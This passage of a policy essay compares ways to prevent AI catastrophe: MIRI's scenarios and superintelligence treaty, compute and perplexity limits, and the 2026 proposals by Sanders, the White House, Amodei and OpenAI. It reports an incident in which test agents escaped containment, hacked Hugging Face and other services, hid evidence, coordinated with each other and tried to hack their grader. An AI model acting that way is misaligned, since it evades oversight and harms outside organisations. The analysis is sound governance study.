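3. Find the necessary conditions, meaning whatever has to be true for a threat model to end in the outcome.
4. Choose precursors that show when one of these conditions is getting close.
5. Set a measurable limit on something that leads to the precursors, such as the computing used to train a model.
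6. Assign duties by deciding who must stay within the limit, who checks, and what happens to anyone who exceeds it.

The table applies these steps to two targets, with one invented threat model for each.

| Step | No human extinction | No event with 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An AI system escapes control, builds an industry that runs without people, and makes the Earth uninhabitable | An AI system that balances a power grid makes an error during a heat wave, and hospitals lose power |
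| Necessary conditions | The system can resist shutdown and keep running without human workers | Nobody catches the error in time, and hospitals lack backup power |
| Precursors | Models break out of test environments; robots run a power station unaided | Near misses and smaller blackouts |
| Measurable limit | Computing used to train a model | Hours of backup power a hospital must have |
| Duties | AI developers everywhere stay below the limit and admit inspectors | Hospitals test their generators, and utilities report failures |

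Necessary conditions are more useful for preventing extinction than for preventing smaller disasters. Killing everyone requires so many things to go wrong (RAND's researchers listed four conditions) that blocking one condition could rule out many threat models at once. Killing 50 people requires much less, and it can happen in ways that have almost no conditions in common. For example, hospital generators could prevent deaths in a blackout, but the same city could still suffer an AI-assisted chemical attack.

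The two targets therefore lead to different priorities. A government with 100 inspectors that wanted only to prevent extinction would send most of them to AI laboratories and large data centers. If it wanted to prevent events that kill 50 people, it would send many of them to hospitals, power companies and chemical suppliers. Both plans would probably include laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A country can do a lot about blackouts on its own and revise its rules after each one. But a single developer abroad could cause extinction despite a national rule meant to prevent it.

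The method has two weaknesses when the target is extinction. People can identify necessary conditions only for the threat models they have thought of. A precursor can also appear too late to act on, because by the time a model has shown that it can resist shutdown, people may be unable to shut it down. Regulators would therefore have to set the limit well below the level at which models become dangerous, without knowing what that level is.

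### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI work through these steps in unusual detail in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They start from four routes to catastrophe. People could lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. Malicious or careless people could misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons. Great powers could fight a war over AI. Or the world could lock in harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

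Despite the agenda's title, loss of control is the only catastrophe it covers that is mainly an extinction risk. Barnett and Scher call it the default result of building superintelligent AI soon and think it would probably kill everyone. According to a later MIRI paper, humanity could probably survive the other kinds of catastrophe. The agenda's target is therefore closer to existential and global catastrophe than to extinction alone.

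They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the legal and technical means to stop AI development, and later stop it until they are confident that it is safe to resume, possibly for decades.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little government intervention.
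- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher rate how much of each risk every scenario involves.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
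| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated at least as well as every other scenario on every risk, so anyone who accepts the ratings should prefer it, whichever risk they fear most. The ranking of the other scenarios depends on which risk policy aims to prevent. Someone who cared only about loss of control would rank the threat of sabotage next, while someone who cared only about war would rank light-touch regulation next.

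The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments and do not measure how likely countries are to agree to a halt. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of getting that agreement separately, along with the slower arrival of AI's benefits. A government that tried for a halt and failed could end up in one of the worse scenarios with less time to prepare.

Each alternative has a weak point. The national project would have to stay ahead of rivals without provoking a war, avoid building misaligned AI, and then not abuse the power it had gained. Threats of sabotage work only if security is strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere. Under light-touch regulation, companies would probably release very capable open models. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defenses could make up for this, because biological weapons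 look much easier to make than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree and would rely on such defenses.

MIRI's first practical goal is the "off switch", the ability to halt AI development if people decide to. Barnett and Scher think this ability should be uncontroversial. Officials who worry about terrorism could support it for their own reasons, as in the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommend. But building the off switch means finding and monitoring large numbers of AI chips, which would give governments considerable power before anyone had agreed to a halt.

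### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI has also drafted the rules for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a threat model in which a misaligned superintelligence permanently disempowers humanity and probably kills everyone. This can happen only if somebody builds such a system. An important precursor is AI that can automate AI research, because it might then produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. The agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate that research.

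Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the proposed limits are low. Developers could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need approval and monitoring. Larger training runs would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

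Verification relies on AI chips being expensive, specialized and made by few companies. Governments would track new chips and look for existing ones using supply records, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities, so they could check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

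Under the 16-chip rule, a small hidden cluster could quickly train a model that should have had approval, but it would take a long time to train a prohibited one. As a rough estimate, if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

Better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI with the same computing power, so the agreement also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to find than a data center, and governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restrictions on AI could expand in this direction.

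The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another competitor would probably reach their level within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore pressure holdouts through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

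Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the agreement's drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and some parts of the agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would have much less reason to accept them.

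An agreement that allows its members to enforce it by disrupting other countries' AI projects could also provoke the kind of conflict that led Barnett and Scher to rate the threat of sabotage as a high risk for war. Broad participation would make this less likely, but countries that had refused to join would be the hardest cases.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work technically if countries adopted it in 2025, but admitted that the political will did not exist and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. One of their precursors may already have arrived. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation.

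### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more visible precursor appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

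The models were working as agents. According to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said that more than 1,000 of them were involved and that they tried to hide evidence of what they had done. He quoted messages the agents exchanged, including "We should obey collective." In Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance.

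Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the event fell far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It gave more reason for alarm about loss of control, because the agents had evaded restrictions, entered other organizations' computers and coordinated with each other. Hiding evidence is also relevant to RAND's condition that AI keep its actions secret, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to kill anyone or could have survived without human workers.

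A regulator needs to know why the agents broke out to decide whether to inspect the test environment or the training process. Better containment is the remedy if OpenAI's test environment was badly built, but it would leave the underlying problem in place if training taught the agents to pursue a score by any means. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, raises both possibilities, ordinary negligence and an uncontrollable technology, but thinks the difference is irrelevant to whether AI safety problems have become real.

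Incidents at other companies leave the question open. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet from outside companies' test environments and entered real organizations' systems without permission. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. Poor containment contributed to at least the Meta case, but the setup mistake doesn't explain why the model attacked anyone once it was online.

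Existing laws do not clearly cover the OpenAI incident. Nobody was hurt, so the case for a report under California's law would rest mainly on the agents' reported attempts to hide evidence. Those attempts would not count if OpenAI had designed the test to provoke deception. The European code's five-day deadline could apply if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The incident still changed what companies did. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei cites the intrusion as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause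 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the companies chose these responses after the incident, and a precursor would be more useful if governments had decided beforehand how to respond to it.

### Four responses in 2026

Politicians and executives who cited the same danger proposed very different goals. Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the bill with Representative Greg Casar on September 23. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence includes any AI capable enough "to destroy or disempower humanity". The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could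 dissolve companies that did.

The bill's definition also covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the press release. A summary quoted by MeriTalk instead describes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range. The difference matters because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on September 3 that the company's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill might ban a product already on sale if matching people is enough, but it might apply only to later models if a system has to exceed them.

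The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas MIRI's agreement would end once developers could build it safely. Supporters include some employees of AI companies. One software engineer at Google DeepMind called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

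The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not name a catastrophe of that kind. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. It concerns technology "operating as intended", especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of its board in charge. The companies also promise that models will not hack into other systems, as the models did in July.

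The accord leaves the companies to work out common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the term for what Sanders wants to ban is now the government's name for AI in general.

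Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists several harms in his September essay, including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. He wants to slow progress without halting it, in three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
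2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He thinks today's models can teach them enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

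Amodei's third step is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because he wants China's cooperation but also supports restricting its access to advanced chips. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. MIRI's agreement would instead give China an equal place on the governing council, but the United States would give up the lead that Amodei wants it to keep.

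Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company winning the race. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". A law could answer Karpf's objection by putting the government in charge, but thezvi's would remain if that law only adopted Anthropic's practices.

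The goal of OpenAI's November 30 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, is closest to preventing permanent disempowerment. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were too far ahead of people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits.

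It does suggest a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1/5, perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

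OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI published.

The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Outcome to prevent | Main requirement | Legal force |
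|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI | Would be law, with prison terms |
| White House Accord | Models not behaving as intended | Company controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Amodei | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Embedded evaluators and slower progress | Would need laws; Anthropic has begun some steps |
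| OpenAI | People losing control of the future | Limits on AI relative to human ability | Not specified |

The outcomes people want to avoid explain only part of their disagreement over policy. Sanders and OpenAI both want to keep AI from disempowering humanity, but Sanders would ban superintelligence and OpenAI would build it within limits. They differ on whether anyone can make such a system safe, and on whether companies can be trusted to judge when it is safe.

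### When companies meet the limit and the danger remains

All these proposals need a measurable stand-in for the outcome, which companies can satisfy without preventing the outcome itself. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed the same problem on a small scale. OpenAI scored them on how well they did a task, and they tried to hack the grader.

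Limits on perplexity or computing would have the same weakness. Perplexity doesn't measure gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model far more capable. Better algorithms and data can also make a model far more capable without more computing. California's law covers only companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that kept every model below that number would have no duties under it, however capable its models became.

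Audits can fail in a similar way. An auditor under the White House Accord would check whether a company's controls work as intended, but controls that do can still be too weak for the next model. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more, because they could watch how a company trains its models and report problems that no agreed test covers. They would still need the power to stop a training run, or someone who would act on their reports.

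Sanders's bill relies less on a stand-in because it directly bans AI with the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. But no safe test can establish that a system has those capabilities, since fully demonstrating them would cause the catastrophe. The new department would have to judge from partial evidence, such as a model's ability to resist shutdown in a simulation. A model that detected the simulation might behave differently.

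MIRI's agreement addresses the problem by letting its members change the computing limits. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year (an invented rate). After five years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of about 2.4 × 10^26 does today, so the council would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep models at the same level. The ban on research is meant to slow these efficiency gains. To set the right limit, though, the council would need to know how capable models trained with that much computing had become, and the limit was meant to make that unnecessary.
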